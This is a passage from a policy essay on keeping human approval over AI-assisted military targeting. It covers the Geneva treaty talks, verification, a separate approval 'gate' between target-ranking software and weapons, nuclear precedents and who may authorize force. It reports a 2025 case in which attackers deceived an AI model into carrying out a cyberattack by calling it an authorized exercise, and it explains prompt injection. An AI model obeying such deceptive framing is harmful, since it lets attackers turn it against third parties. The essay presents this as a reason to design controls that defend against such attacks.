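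Under the American formula, the 40 seconds alone would not determine whether the arrangement was acceptable. Reviewers would ask what the staff had done before the entry reached the officer, and they might approve the arrangement if an analyst had spent the night on the entry. British policy would allow the same reasoning, and it could also permit the searching drone if a commander had set the area, the hours and the type of building. An Australian investigator would examine every layer and might blame the person who let a day-old image into the system, but not the officer.

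The formulas differ most when applied to ordinary buildings on a busy day, when headquarters software is most useful. They would differ much less for a tank in an empty field.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked their expert group to write "elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be binding.

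The group's draft of December 2025 stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep these weapons within the law. The wording seems to combine the British, American and campaigners' phrases. Under the draft, states "should" provide this control through measures such as limits on targets, duration and area, and should reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The draft also included a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit.

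The group adopted its final report on the night of September 4, 2026, after the United States and Russia insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped ethical considerations and any reference to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil regretted the weaker prohibitions. Norway pointed out that the report no longer required human authorization for material changes to a weapon's mission and targets, which was the requirement closest to an approval gate.

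Delegates also quoted the key phrase in a new order, as "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both words. Here "human" clearly describes only "judgment", so a state could argue that software may exercise the control. France read the report as confirming that humans exercise control. The point is therefore open, and a treaty should not leave it to word order.

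The Washington Post reported that the two countries had also removed a requirement for humans to review targets that AI selects, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Neither the December draft nor Human Rights Watch's summary of the September one explicitly contains this requirement. The Post may have been paraphrasing either the clause on legal assessment by a human or a late addition. Tan's Xinhua account of the same story, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that the two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

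The parties met again in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Russia maintained that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own forms of control. The United States favored voluntary norms. Türkiye had already stated for the record that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. India wanted more deliberation, and China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

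On the last night of the UN arms conference, at about two in the morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold favors a treaty and calls the result non-committal. Switzerland, which presided, called it a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterward whether it will be binding.

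Support for a treaty has grown, though the counts measure different things. In September 2025, 42 states jointly asked for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. In November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98, but its total includes states that are only "open to" negotiating a binding instrument.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so one state cannot block it. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. That resolution led to consultations in New York the following May. In November 2025, 156 states supported the next resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but the United States joined Russia in voting no. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called that text "a modest approach" because it did not launch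 negotiations. These resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can adopt a treaty, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus elsewhere.

### Whether the rule would cover target-ranking software

The Geneva drafts do not cover software that only makes recommendations. The December version applies to a combination of "weapons and technological components" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. A program that ranks targets at headquarters falls outside this definition because it includes no weapon and an officer intervenes before anyone fires.

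The definition could cover some of this software. Before the group adopted its report, the chair told states that the definition turns on what a system "is capable of doing", not its purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. Suppose that ranking software sends fire orders to a robotic launcher, and that an administrator can turn off the setting that requires approval. The combination is then capable of attacking without a human even while the setting is on, so it arguably falls under the definition.

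The chair also distinguished between a category of target and a specific group, much as the directive does. A weapon that a person sends after a particular formation can fall outside the definition, but only if the personnel "have themselves determined" the group. A lawyer could argue that an officer who accepts the top entry on a list after three seconds has not determined the group. States have not endorsed that reading, and the chair was probably not thinking of ranked lists.

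States discuss other military AI separately. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2024, and the US-led Political Declaration applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons. Maven is therefore covered by the voluntary rules but mostly falls outside the proposed binding ones. Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements* reports that fewer than half of the countries at the latest summit on responsible military AI signed even a non-binding declaration, and that the United States and China abstained.

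### How one state could check another's approvals

Arms inspectors can verify a limit on missiles by counting them, but they have no comparable way to verify human judgment. Two launchers with identical hardware may differ by one line of software that determines whether they wait for an officer's approval. A state could show inspectors the version that waits and install the other when a war starts. Even a genuine log of approvals would not prove that anyone had read the AI's recommendations.

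Some cheating would still leave evidence. The drones at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so investigators could tell that nobody had approved the final target after launch. Other governments could also ask to see a state's duty roster and compare it with the number of strikes. If the state claims that its officers spend ten minutes on each target, hitting 1,000 targets in a day would take about 167 hours of their time, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts.

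The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that states keep sealed records of human control. For each approval, a state would deposit a hash of the record with a neutral body. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. If another state later questioned a strike, the first could open that record and show that nobody had altered it since the deposit. This would expose approvals written after the fact without revealing secrets about other strikes, but it would not catch an officer who had approved everything without looking.

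Supporters of a treaty reply that the law of war has always worked without this kind of proof. No inspector watches a commander weigh proportionality, and the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system. Even without inspections, a treaty would give military lawyers a rule to cite and affect what manufacturers build and what allies are willing to share. But the laser ban makes such a treaty look easier to keep than it would be, because few armies badly wanted blinding lasers, while many want faster targeting. A state that suspects its enemy of skipping approvals also has a strong reason to do the same.

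This problem favors the ICRC's target rules over a general duty of control. If a drone without an antenna searches for people and kills them, the wreckage and the victims are evidence of a violation. But a strike on a warehouse leaves the same crater whether an officer approved it too quickly or spent an hour on the decision.

Singapore raised a different objection in September, that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have the most capable weapons. Supporters can point to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW. The United States and Russia never joined, but most other countries did, and dozens destroyed their stockpiles. In 2025, however, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave, fearing a Russian attack. A treaty is harder to drop than a Pentagon directive, but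 a state at peace can leave the landmine treaty six months after giving notice.

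## How to build a gate that a recommendation cannot pass on its own

A launcher fires when its software receives a fire order in the right format, even if a directive, statute or treaty requires an officer's approval. If a ranking program can send that order, its recommendation can become a strike without that approval. An old remedy in computer security is to give the program that proposes an action no power to carry it out, and to have a separate component check for permission every time. Many companies handle payments this way. A clerk can prepare a transfer, but no money leaves the bank until a manager signs.

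### Keeping the recommendation away from the weapon

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on controlling AI agents, programs that operate other software on a person's behalf. The security principles it applies are much older than AI agents and suit a targeting system well, though the paper is not about weapons.

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its job needs. A ranking program has to read intelligence and write to a list of nominations, but it does not need a password, key or network connection to a launcher and should have none. Complete mediation means checking every action when it happens instead of once at login, so an officer's sign-in at six in the morning does not count as approval of a strike at nine.

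Designers also have to avoid creating a "confused deputy", a program that uses its powers on behalf of a person or program that lacks them. Suppose the software link to an artillery battery accepts any order that arrives from the headquarters network. The ranking program has no authority to fire, but if it sends an order over that network, the link will forward it to the guns. The link has to check who authorized each order as well as where it came from.

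In a design that follows these principles, the ranking software can only nominate targets. An approval station shows each nomination to an officer and turns the officer's decision into a signed record. The gate, a separate program, compares each fire order with those records and either releases or refuses it. The launcher accepts orders only from the gate.

The officer signs the approval digitally by inserting a card that holds a secret key. The card computes a code from the key and the details of the approval. If anyone later changes even one digit of the coordinates, the code no longer matches and the gate rejects the order. The ranking software has no card, so it cannot produce a valid approval even when it malfunctions.

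The gate should be small and contain no machine learning. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) advises engineers to keep safety software physically and functionally separate from other software. Its example is a ground robot whose stability checks run on a different processor from its navigation. The gate also doesn't need access to the AI model's internals. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, describes a warehouse robot whose planner proposes moving toward a pallet. A separate authority can reject the movement because the evidence does not support it, without examining how the planner produced it.

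The gate fails if the launcher can also receive orders by another route. Engineers have to find every connection to the weapon, including those for maintenance and training, and either put it behind the gate or remove it.

### The release rule

The gate refuses by default. It releases an order only if the answer to every one of these questions is yes:

1. Did an officer whose identity the gate has confirmed sign an approval for this order?
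2. Does that officer currently hold authority for this class of target and this level of expected civilian harm?
3. Do the target, weapon, place and time in the order match the approval?
4. Is the approval unexpired, unrevoked and unused?
5. Do the latest data still agree with the facts on which the officer relied?

If any answer is no, or if the gate cannot get an answer, the gate refuses, records the reason and alerts the officer. The Department of Defense guide similarly recommends that uncrewed systems recognize an invalid command as invalid, not perform it, report it, and go to a preset action such as doing nothing.

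The gate checks an officer's authority against a table, signed by the commander, that lists who may approve what. The ranking program must not be able to edit this table, or it could grant authority to whichever officer was available.

The match can't be exact to the meter when the target moves, so an approval for a vehicle should include a boundary within which the attack may take place. The officer sets the boundary, and the gate checks that the attack falls inside it. Each approval should also cover only a stated number of shots. Otherwise the gate could release a second rocket under the same approval an hour later, when rescuers have reached the wreckage.

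The last question is what happens when circumstances change after the officer signs. Any material change should cancel the approval and require a new one. Reasonable triggers include movement outside the boundary, a higher estimate of civilian harm, the discovery of a protected site nearby, or a break in the tracking of the target. Commanders and their lawyers should set these thresholds in advance, because a program that set its own could keep its recommendations approved despite material changes. Thresholds that are too tight will have officers approving the same targets all day, and they may stop reading the requests, while loose ones will allow strikes under conditions the approving officer never saw.

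### A launcher 650 meters from a clinic

Here is an invented example. At 14:02 a ranking program nominates a truck-mounted rocket launcher parked at a disused brickworks. A clinic stands 650 meters to the east. An analyst confirms the launcher on new drone video. A weapons specialist recommends one guided rocket and estimates that it will kill no civilians.

The commander's table lets a major approve attacks on military vehicles if the estimate is zero and no medical site is within 500 meters. Attacks closer to a medical site go to the brigade commander. At 14:20 the major reviews the evidence and approves one rocket against this launcher, within 50 meters of where it is parked, until 14:50. At 14:24 the order reaches the gate, every check passes, and the gate releases it to the battery.

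Now suppose the order does not reach the gate until 14:33, and by then the launcher has driven 400 meters toward the clinic. The launcher is now 250 meters from the clinic and 350 meters outside the approved circle. The gate's result depends on whether somebody has updated the aim point.

| Check | 14:24, launcher at the brickworks | 14:33, order with the new position | 14:33, order with the old position |
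|---|---|---|---|
| Approver's identity | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Approver's authority | Pass | Fail: clinic within 500 meters | Pass |
| Match with the approval | Pass | Fail: outside the circle | Pass |
| Unexpired, unrevoked, unused | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Facts still current | Pass | Fail: launcher has moved | Fail: launcher has moved |

An order with the new position fails the match, and the major cannot fix that by signing again, because a major has no authority to approve a target so close to the clinic. The request has to go to the brigade commander, who might choose a smaller weapon, wait for the launcher to leave, or reject the strike.

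The order with the old position is more troubling because it matches the approval. A gate that only compared the two documents would allow a rocket to be fired at a place the launcher had left, where someone else might now be. To catch this, the gate needs current tracking data, preferably from a sensor the ranking program did not use.

The gate controls only the release of the order, but the danger continues while the rocket is in the air. At 30 kilometers an hour, the launcher would cover those 400 meters in 48 seconds. A rocket aimed at fixed coordinates would hit the brickworks, but a missile that followed the vehicle could explode close to the clinic. An approval for a homing weapon should therefore set a boundary for the impact as well as the launch, and somebody should be able to call off the attack.

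If the gate works and is the only route to the launcher, every order that gets through has a valid approval from someone entitled to give it. The gate cannot guarantee that the approval was well judged. If a gate like this had controlled the strike on the school in Minab, an officer with the right authority could have approved that exact building based on the old record, and the gate would have released the missile. The last check would have helped only if someone had given it newer information about the building.

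### Runtime authority

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes something close to this gate for autonomous systems in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Directive 3000.09 has no mechanism to ensure that anyone exercises judgment before a weapon acts. Oktenli would add one called "runtime authority," a layer outside the AI that controls what the AI may do while it runs.

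One reason to put the approval gate outside the AI is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. Attackers linked to a state deceived the company's model by presenting the operation as an authorized defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an attack on roughly thirty organizations. Its own safeguards did little to prevent this because the attackers controlled its input. A separate check that ignores the attackers' text is much harder to mislead in this way.

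Surapani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about "prompt injection", in which text from an outsider redirects a model that reads it. They treat it as a failure of authorization because it lets the outsider use the user's powers. A targeting model that summarizes captured documents or intercepted messages could encounter such text. With a gate in place, the text might still lead to a bad nomination, but no strike could follow unless an officer approved it.

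Oktenli would also require affirmative authorization rather than veto control, so the system would pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorization did not arrive within a set time.

The amount of human involvement would depend on what is at stake. A drone could move or collect more sensor data by itself, but a human would have to authorize a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. For each proposed action, the layer would either act, hand the decision to a human, hold, or abort.

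The essay leaves unclear whether every strike would need a person's approval. It requires approval for a strike that "risks irreversible harm", which would seem to include all killing, but its example is a munition near civilian infrastructure. A companion essay by Oktenli, also for the Modern War Institute, discusses weapons that execute "preapproved engagement logic" without new human input. Depending on its settings, runtime authority could therefore enforce either an officer's approval of each target or limits that a commander set in advance. If the AI rates a target as low-risk and the layer accepts that rating, the AI has effectively approved its own action, so the rating should come from a separate source, such as the no-strike list.

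The companion essay deals with permissions that a weapon loses and then regains. Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, loses its data link and satellite navigation. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. A few seconds later, it receives one good position reading. If that reading restores permission at once, the weapon may attack based on a moment of clear reception, and an enemy who jams its signals can influence when it attacks.

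Oktenli proposes that permission should shrink immediately but return slowly. Engineers call this kind of difference hysteresis. A thermostat uses it to avoid switching every few seconds, turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. A weapon might need steady evidence for a set period, confirmation from a second sensor, or new input from an operator before it could attack again.

Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence behind it, including the sensor frame, the target's track and the model version. Applied literally, this rule would cancel a permission with every new video frame, perhaps thirty times a second, so it works only with thresholds for what counts as a material change.

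An enemy who knows that jamming reduces a weapon's permissions has good reason to jam constantly. Oktenli replies that the weapon can still be allowed to navigate, watch and report, and that leaving all its permissions unchanged would let it fire under uncertainty without defeating the jamming. This is right about safety, but the military disadvantage remains because jamming can still keep a drone from attacking a tank.

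It is harder to stop many small, permissible steps from adding up to serious harm. Surapani and colleagues list limits on the combined effect of actions among the main unsolved problems in their field. Suppose a commander may approve any strike with an estimate below one civilian death. Fifty strikes estimated at 0.4 deaths each would all pass, but together they would be expected to kill about 20 civilians. A gate can keep a running total of the estimates and send the next request to a higher commander once the total reaches a set limit. Other combined effects are harder to count. For example, each of four bridges may be a lawful target, but destroying all four could cut a town off from its only hospital.

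### Coded locks, two people and two messages

The armed forces built gates for nuclear weapons long before AI. On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy decided to buy "permissive links" for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces (White House order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

These devices became known as permissive action links. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes each as a coded lock on the circuits that prepare a weapon for arming. A similar system requires codes before the launch of an intercontinental missile. In some cases the military also removes a critical component and stores it separately until a message authorizes use. The people who hold the weapon therefore lack something they need to use it. The signed approval serves the same purpose in a strike gate, because the battery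 has the rocket but only the officer can sign.

The manual adds that the requirement for positive control "does not change" in war. That standard is useful for conventional gates too, so staff should not be able to switch them off during heavy fighting.

A coded lock can verify that an order is authorized, but not that its target is well chosen. That may be enough for nuclear weapons, where the president has sole authority and the target plans are years old. But software can propose a thousand new conventional targets in a day, so a gate for conventional weapons has to tie each approval to a particular target.

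Nuclear forces also require two people. A 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction creates "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task, so that nobody acting alone can perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure on a nuclear weapon. The Titan II missile would not launch unless two keys were turned at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, *Two-man rule*, 2018).

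A second approver protects against one officer's mistake or bad intentions, but much less against a shared error, because two officers who read the same outdated record will probably agree. The second officer should start from different evidence and decide before learning the first officer's decision.

Requiring two approvals also doubles the time officers spend on review. If each review takes ten minutes, requiring a second one only for the 50 riskiest targets would add about eight hours, or one person's shift. The two-person rule is even more useful for protecting the gate's settings. Changes to the authority table or the thresholds affect every later strike, and they are rare enough that there is time for two people to sign them.

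Separate arming and firing steps are a third precedent. The Department of Defense guide recommends that an uncrewed system fire only after receiving at least two independent messages in the right order, each triggered by a separate action. The platform that launches the weapon should not be the source of both messages. Each weapon should respond only to messages that carry its own identifier, and crews should connect its power as late as possible. With these safeguards, a single corrupted message or careless action can't fire the weapon.

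The guide's wording leaves a gap because the messages come from a "control entity", which can be a human or authorized software. The same software could therefore send both messages on a single decision, with no person involved. Another precept requires a human operator to approve engagements that a classification algorithm recommends, but the guide's precepts are advice, and a program can depart from them if it documents why. To close the gap, a designer should let the crew send the arming message but block the firing message until the gate has accepted an officer's approval.

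Every gate of this kind also has to balance two possible failures. Nuclear planners want a lawful order always to work and an unauthorized one never to work. They call this the always/never dilemma, as *When the world's at stake* explains in War on the Rocks.

Designers can't minimize both the bad orders that get through and the valid orders that are blocked. Suppose a gate is out of service 1 percent of the time and wrongly releases one bad order in 10,000. If two gates must agree, one bad order in 100 million gets through, but about 2 percent of valid orders are blocked. If either gate is enough, only one valid order in 10,000 is blocked, but bad orders get through twice as often as with one gate. For an attack on a building, designers should require both gates to approve. For a ship's defense against missiles, they might reasonably accept approval from either gate, within limits the captain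 has set. The figures assume that the gates fail independently, which is unlikely if both run the same code.

The nuclear record supports keeping such systems simple. False alarms in nuclear command systems over the past 50 years never led to a loss, and *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* credits this mostly to very conservative engineering. Its author, a specialist in the safety of complex systems, worries that designers will be tempted to use newer and less trustworthy techniques.

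### What the officer sees

Even a perfect gate is of little use if the officer sees only a label, a percentage and a button. Oktenli warns in *Military AI confidence you cannot see* that the people who oversee such systems increasingly do little more than accept or reject a confidence score. A score of 92 percent might mean that 92 of every 100 vehicles the model labeled as launchers in tests were launchers. It is not the chance that a strike is lawful, and it may not hold in snow if the test vehicles were in a desert.

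The screen should show the evidence before the model's output, so that officers form their own judgment before the output can influence it. In the brickworks example, the major would first see the drone video without a colored box around the truck, along with a map of nearby homes and protected sites. The major would record what the vehicle appears to be, and then the screen would show the model's label, its score and the target's rank. If this added 30 seconds per target, 1,000 targets would take a little over eight additional hours of officers' time.

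Each piece of evidence should be labeled with its source and the date it was collected. The date it was copied into the system is not enough, because a file copied yesterday can contain a ten-year-old description of a building. If three reports rely on the same old record, the screen should count them as one source. The HALO Act would also require real-time or near-real-time feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data.

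Rejecting a target should be at least as easy as approving it. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, a tired officer has a reason to approve. The Department of Defense guide recommends making the actions that most affect safety the easiest to perform, and rejecting a bad strike is surely one of them. The officer should also be able to ask for more information, which the gate would treat as a refusal until a new decision arrives. No button should approve a whole list at once, because the gate would then receive valid signatures for targets that the officer may not have opened.

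The guide also recommends keeping the controls for search and identification separate from those for firing, and placing on-screen buttons where a slip is least likely to send a command. It recommends common controls across different systems for functions such as manual override. An operator who moves from one drone to another should not have to search for the abort switch.

### When the link fails

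If the connection fails before an approval reaches the gate, the gate refuses the order.

The right response is less obvious when the failure comes after approval. The Department of Defense guide describes a drone that receives an order to fire, with its weapons already powered, just before its link drops. If the link returns, the drone and its weapons should go to "the planned or expected state". That is too vague, because the expected state could be one in which the drone is about to fire. It would be safer to cancel any order the drone has not carried out and require a new approval after it reconnects. The guide does suggest limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid, so that an old fire order can't arrive twenty minutes late and take effect.

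A drone that is out of contact also cannot receive a revocation. Suppose the major's approval runs until 14:50, but at 14:25 a patrol reports children at the brickworks and the major revokes the approval. A gate at headquarters stops the strike immediately, but if the gate is aboard a drone without a link, the approval remains usable for another 25 minutes. For a drone that is likely to lose contact, an approval should last perhaps five minutes instead of thirty. Expiry also depends on an accurate clock, so a gate that can't establish the time should block the strike.

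A machine that holds fire still needs instructions for what to do next. An aircraft has to keep flying, so it might return to base or go to an area where it can reconnect. One of the guide's examples is a ground robot that loses communications on a slope and rolls into people or vehicles. Because stopping isn't always safe, designers need to choose a safe state for each machine and each phase of a mission.

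### Records and tests

After a strike, investigators need to know what the officer saw as well as what the officer signed. The record should include a copy of the screen, the age of each source, the version of the model, the result of every check and the time between opening the request and approving it. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* recommends similar logs, with snapshots of the evidence and a code for the reason for each decision. The system should store the record where neither the officer nor the software's supplier can alter it.

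The gate should record refusals too, because they show which mistakes people caught and which checks caught the rest. Approval times are also useful evidence, since nobody can seriously claim that each of 60 approvals logged in four minutes got careful thought. Surapani and colleagues found few documented systems in which people could reliably trace every important action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person had delegated, and challenge it later, so designers of military gates may have few working models to copy.

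Testing the gate is easier than testing the AI. Testers can start with a valid approval and change one detail at a time, such as the officer, the weapon, the target's position or the minute of the order. The gate must refuse every order outside the approval. Because the gate is small and follows fixed rules, engineers may also be able to prove mathematically that its program cannot release an order unless all five checks pass, whereas there is no comparable proof that an image model will recognize every school.

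Such a proof would cover the program but not the wiring, the officers' cards or the accuracy of the authority table. Even *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), which sets standards to "prevent" unauthorized arming and launch, defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility, without "absolute assurance", so nobody should promise more for a gate that handles a thousand conventional strikes in a day.

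Tests also need to run over time and under attack. Oktenli's companion essay reports that DoD Manual 5000.101 already calls for testing AI-enabled systems against electronic attack and deceptive inputs, but does not explicitly call for measuring a weapon's permissions over time. Oktenli wants testers to plot those permissions during jamming to see whether they shrink when they should and whether they return too soon. Engineers should repeat the tests after each software update, including updates to the ranking program, since a new data format could leave the gate unable to read a harm estimate, in which case it should refuse.

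The officers and the software should be tested together. In an exercise, testers could insert a recommendation based on an old image and see whether the officer notices its age, has time to ask for a new one, and can easily reject the target. Under the HALO Act, testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time and can challenge recommendations. Congress should change "may" to "shall", because tests of the gate's code alone would not reveal that officers had too little time to read the evidence.

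## Who is qualified to authorize force

An officer can be qualified to authorize force in three senses, and a sound approval needs all three. The first is legal authority, which comes from rank, post and a grant of target engagement authority. The second is competence, which requires training in the law of war and in the limits and usual failures of the particular system. The third is being in a position to judge, with current information, enough time, and a lawyer and an intelligence analyst to consult. Of these, seniority supplies only part of the legal authority. An approval gate can check that an officer's name is on the commander's list of approvers, but this does not establish whether the officer knows what the ranking software tends to get wrong or has seen an image from the past week.

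### How an approval fails

Rules of engagement reserve some targets for senior commanders partly because those commanders may know about plans that junior officers don't. For example, a captain in a strike cell, the team that handles targets as they appear, might use software that ranks a road bridge first. The captain knows the software well, has live video and has talked to a lawyer, but the rules reserve bridges for the theater commander. The captain approves the strike anyway, and the missile destroys the bridge without hurting any civilians. Two days later, a friendly brigade arrives to cross the bridge, a plan the theater commander knew about but the captain did not.

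Suppose a brigade commander has full authority, live video and half an hour to review a target identified by an AI model. On thermal cameras, the model mistakes grain dryers for a radar unit's generator trucks. The operators have learned this, but nobody has told the commander, who sees a hot, boxy shape that matches the label and approves the strike. Another half hour would not help, because the commander has no reason to suspect a grain dryer.

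In the strike on the school in Minab, the approver was in no position to judge. A general with a law degree would have made the same mistake using the same outdated record. According to The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of 'maximum' engagement from US in Iran*, if US forces believed the building was military, the issue is how strict their rules were for verifying a target. Requiring a recent image of a building before anyone may approve a strike on it would make part of "position to judge" a condition of authority.

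### How authority reaches the approver

Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* describes how American commanders pass down the authority to strike through layers of rules of engagement. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs signs standing rules for operations abroad, last updated in 2005. Each four-star theater command, such as Central Command, adapts them to its campaign. Planners and military lawyers draft that version, and the commander approves it. Lower headquarters adapt it again, at as many as nine levels, until a soldier gets a pocket-sized card. Each set of rules must stay within the limits of the one above it. A commander who needs a weapon or tactic that the rules reserve for a higher level can ask for permission to use it.

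Leaders can change who approves strikes without changing the targets. At first, only the head of Central Command could decide how much risk to civilians was acceptable in a strike on the Islamic State. Around April 2016, the coalition gave that decision to the commander of the task force fighting the group, or the deputy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. In 2025, the Trump administration let high-ranking officers strike targets already designated as terrorists without asking the White House. Military leaders had complained that White House involvement made them too slow, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). An official told CBS News that the faster process could weaken terrorist groups sooner but also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

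An officer who receives new authority doesn't automatically receive the lawyers and analysts who supported the previous holder. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses Hegseth of weakening the posts and mechanisms meant to keep US forces within the law of war. If so, lower-level commanders have been receiving more authority without some of the advice that should come with it.

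### How a damage estimate changes the approver

Strikes that pose a greater risk to civilians usually need more senior approval. The Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, as quoted by The Cipher Brief, mentions procedures for presenting such attacks "to more senior commanders for decision". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) explains how staff measure the risk. Later instructions have replaced it, but it shows how such a system works.

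An analyst marks out the area around the target that a weapon's effects could reach. If no civilian building or other protected object lies inside it, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If one does, the analyst moves to the next of five levels, each of which requires closer analysis and usually restricts the weapon more. At level four, guided bombs generally have to explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. At level five, the analyst estimates civilian casualties, using tables of how many people each type of building usually holds. If the expected casualties exceed a cutoff in the rules of engagement, the strike goes to a special review for sensitive targets.

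If the cutoff is five civilian casualties, a strike on a workshop beside an office block might have an estimate of two at midnight and thirty at noon. The same officer could approve the strike at midnight but would have to refer it up the chain of command at noon. Above the cutoff, the decision could go to the head of the air operations center, the theater commander, the defense secretary or the president, according to Defense Daily. The Pentagon dropped the numerical cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, so current rules may assign approval authority differently.

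This is a sensible way to ration senior officers' time, but it assumes that the staff have identified the target correctly. The method estimates harm to bystanders, which excludes soldiers in a barracks. If an old record lists a school as a barracks, the estimate may omit the pupils inside, and the error may leave the decision with a junior approver when it should have gone to a senior one. The method also leaves out passing cars, people walking down the street and secondary explosions. Commanders could partly address the identification problem by referring strikes to senior officers when the identification is weak, for example when it depends on one source or an old image, even if the estimated harm is low.

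### What training the approver needs

The 2015 instruction requires the people who make the estimates to qualify through a standard course, obtain certification and learn the rules of engagement for their theater. The Joint Staff keeps a register of these people.

The requirements are looser for AI tools that propose targets. The certification requirement in Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon operators, and the department's "traceable" principle doesn't specify a course or test. None of these documents requires an officer who approves strikes from a ranked list to qualify on the software that produced the list, though a unit may require it under its own procedures.

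In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, proposes that every unit with these AI tools require training and regular certification. The training would teach people to recognize flawed or incomplete inputs, and the certification would include exercises that test their judgments about distinction and proportionality. The system for certifying damage analysts would be a good template, but an update can change an AI model overnight, whereas the blast of a 500-pound bomb stays the same for years. A certificate should therefore lapse when tests show that a new version of the model fails in new ways.

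### An operator, a strike cell or an admiral

| Approver | Authority | Competence | Position to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Narrow | Knows the software's quirks, often less law | Sees the live picture but may have few advisers |
| Strike-cell commander | Delegated, up to set limits | Can draw on specialists | Live picture and advisers in the room, but many requests |
| Senior commander | Broad | Knows the campaign, rarely the model | Mostly summaries, with time for only a few targets |

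For most targets, the strike-cell commander is the best choice to authorize force. The joint targeting manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* both favor the command post with the best information, which should also have a direct line to the weapon's operators. A cell can also combine different kinds of knowledge. According to Trabucco and Larsen, the Israeli team that reviews recommendations from Gospel, a system that proposes targets such as buildings, includes a lawyer, an intelligence officer, an operations officer, an engineer and a munitions expert.

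An operator can reasonably approve a narrow class of targets, such as artillery that is firing at their own unit. The Law of War Manual lets subordinates make these judgments unless someone directs otherwise. But Ezekannagha warns against delegating to whoever happens to be running the software. Senior commanders should keep the decisions that depend on what only they know, such as the one about the captain's bridge, and those that pose the greatest risk to civilians.

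The HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would put a designated commander in charge of everything it covers. The designated commander is the highest-ranking officer with "operational or administrative" authority over the weapon. Administrative authority typically means responsibility for matters such as personnel, equipment and training. A general who handles those matters and never sees a target list could therefore become the designated commander by outranking everyone who does.

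Even on the operational side, a theater's top admiral would not have time to examine each target. The admiral also could not authorize force in name only, because the system's design must "require the designated commander to exercise ultimate discretion".

The bill could be read to make the commander accountable for a whole class of engagements, which would let the admiral set limits and leave individual targets to others, but it does not specify who those others are. The same problem affects its training rule, which would require operators and designated commanders to review training and doctrine every quarter, more than the directive asks of commanders. An admiral with 15 covered systems would have 60 reviews a year, but the major who looks at the targets might have none.

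A better definition would name the officer who holds engagement authority for the particular attack, has qualified on the system and can see the current evidence. The admiral would be accountable for choosing that officer well.

### What a reasonable commander would do

The law judges an approver by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, even if the result was terrible. One source of this standard is the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway as they retreated in 1944. He wrongly believed Soviet forces were close behind. The Nuremberg judges convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of the devastation because, as Trabucco and Larsen explain, he had acted on his judgment and the information he had.

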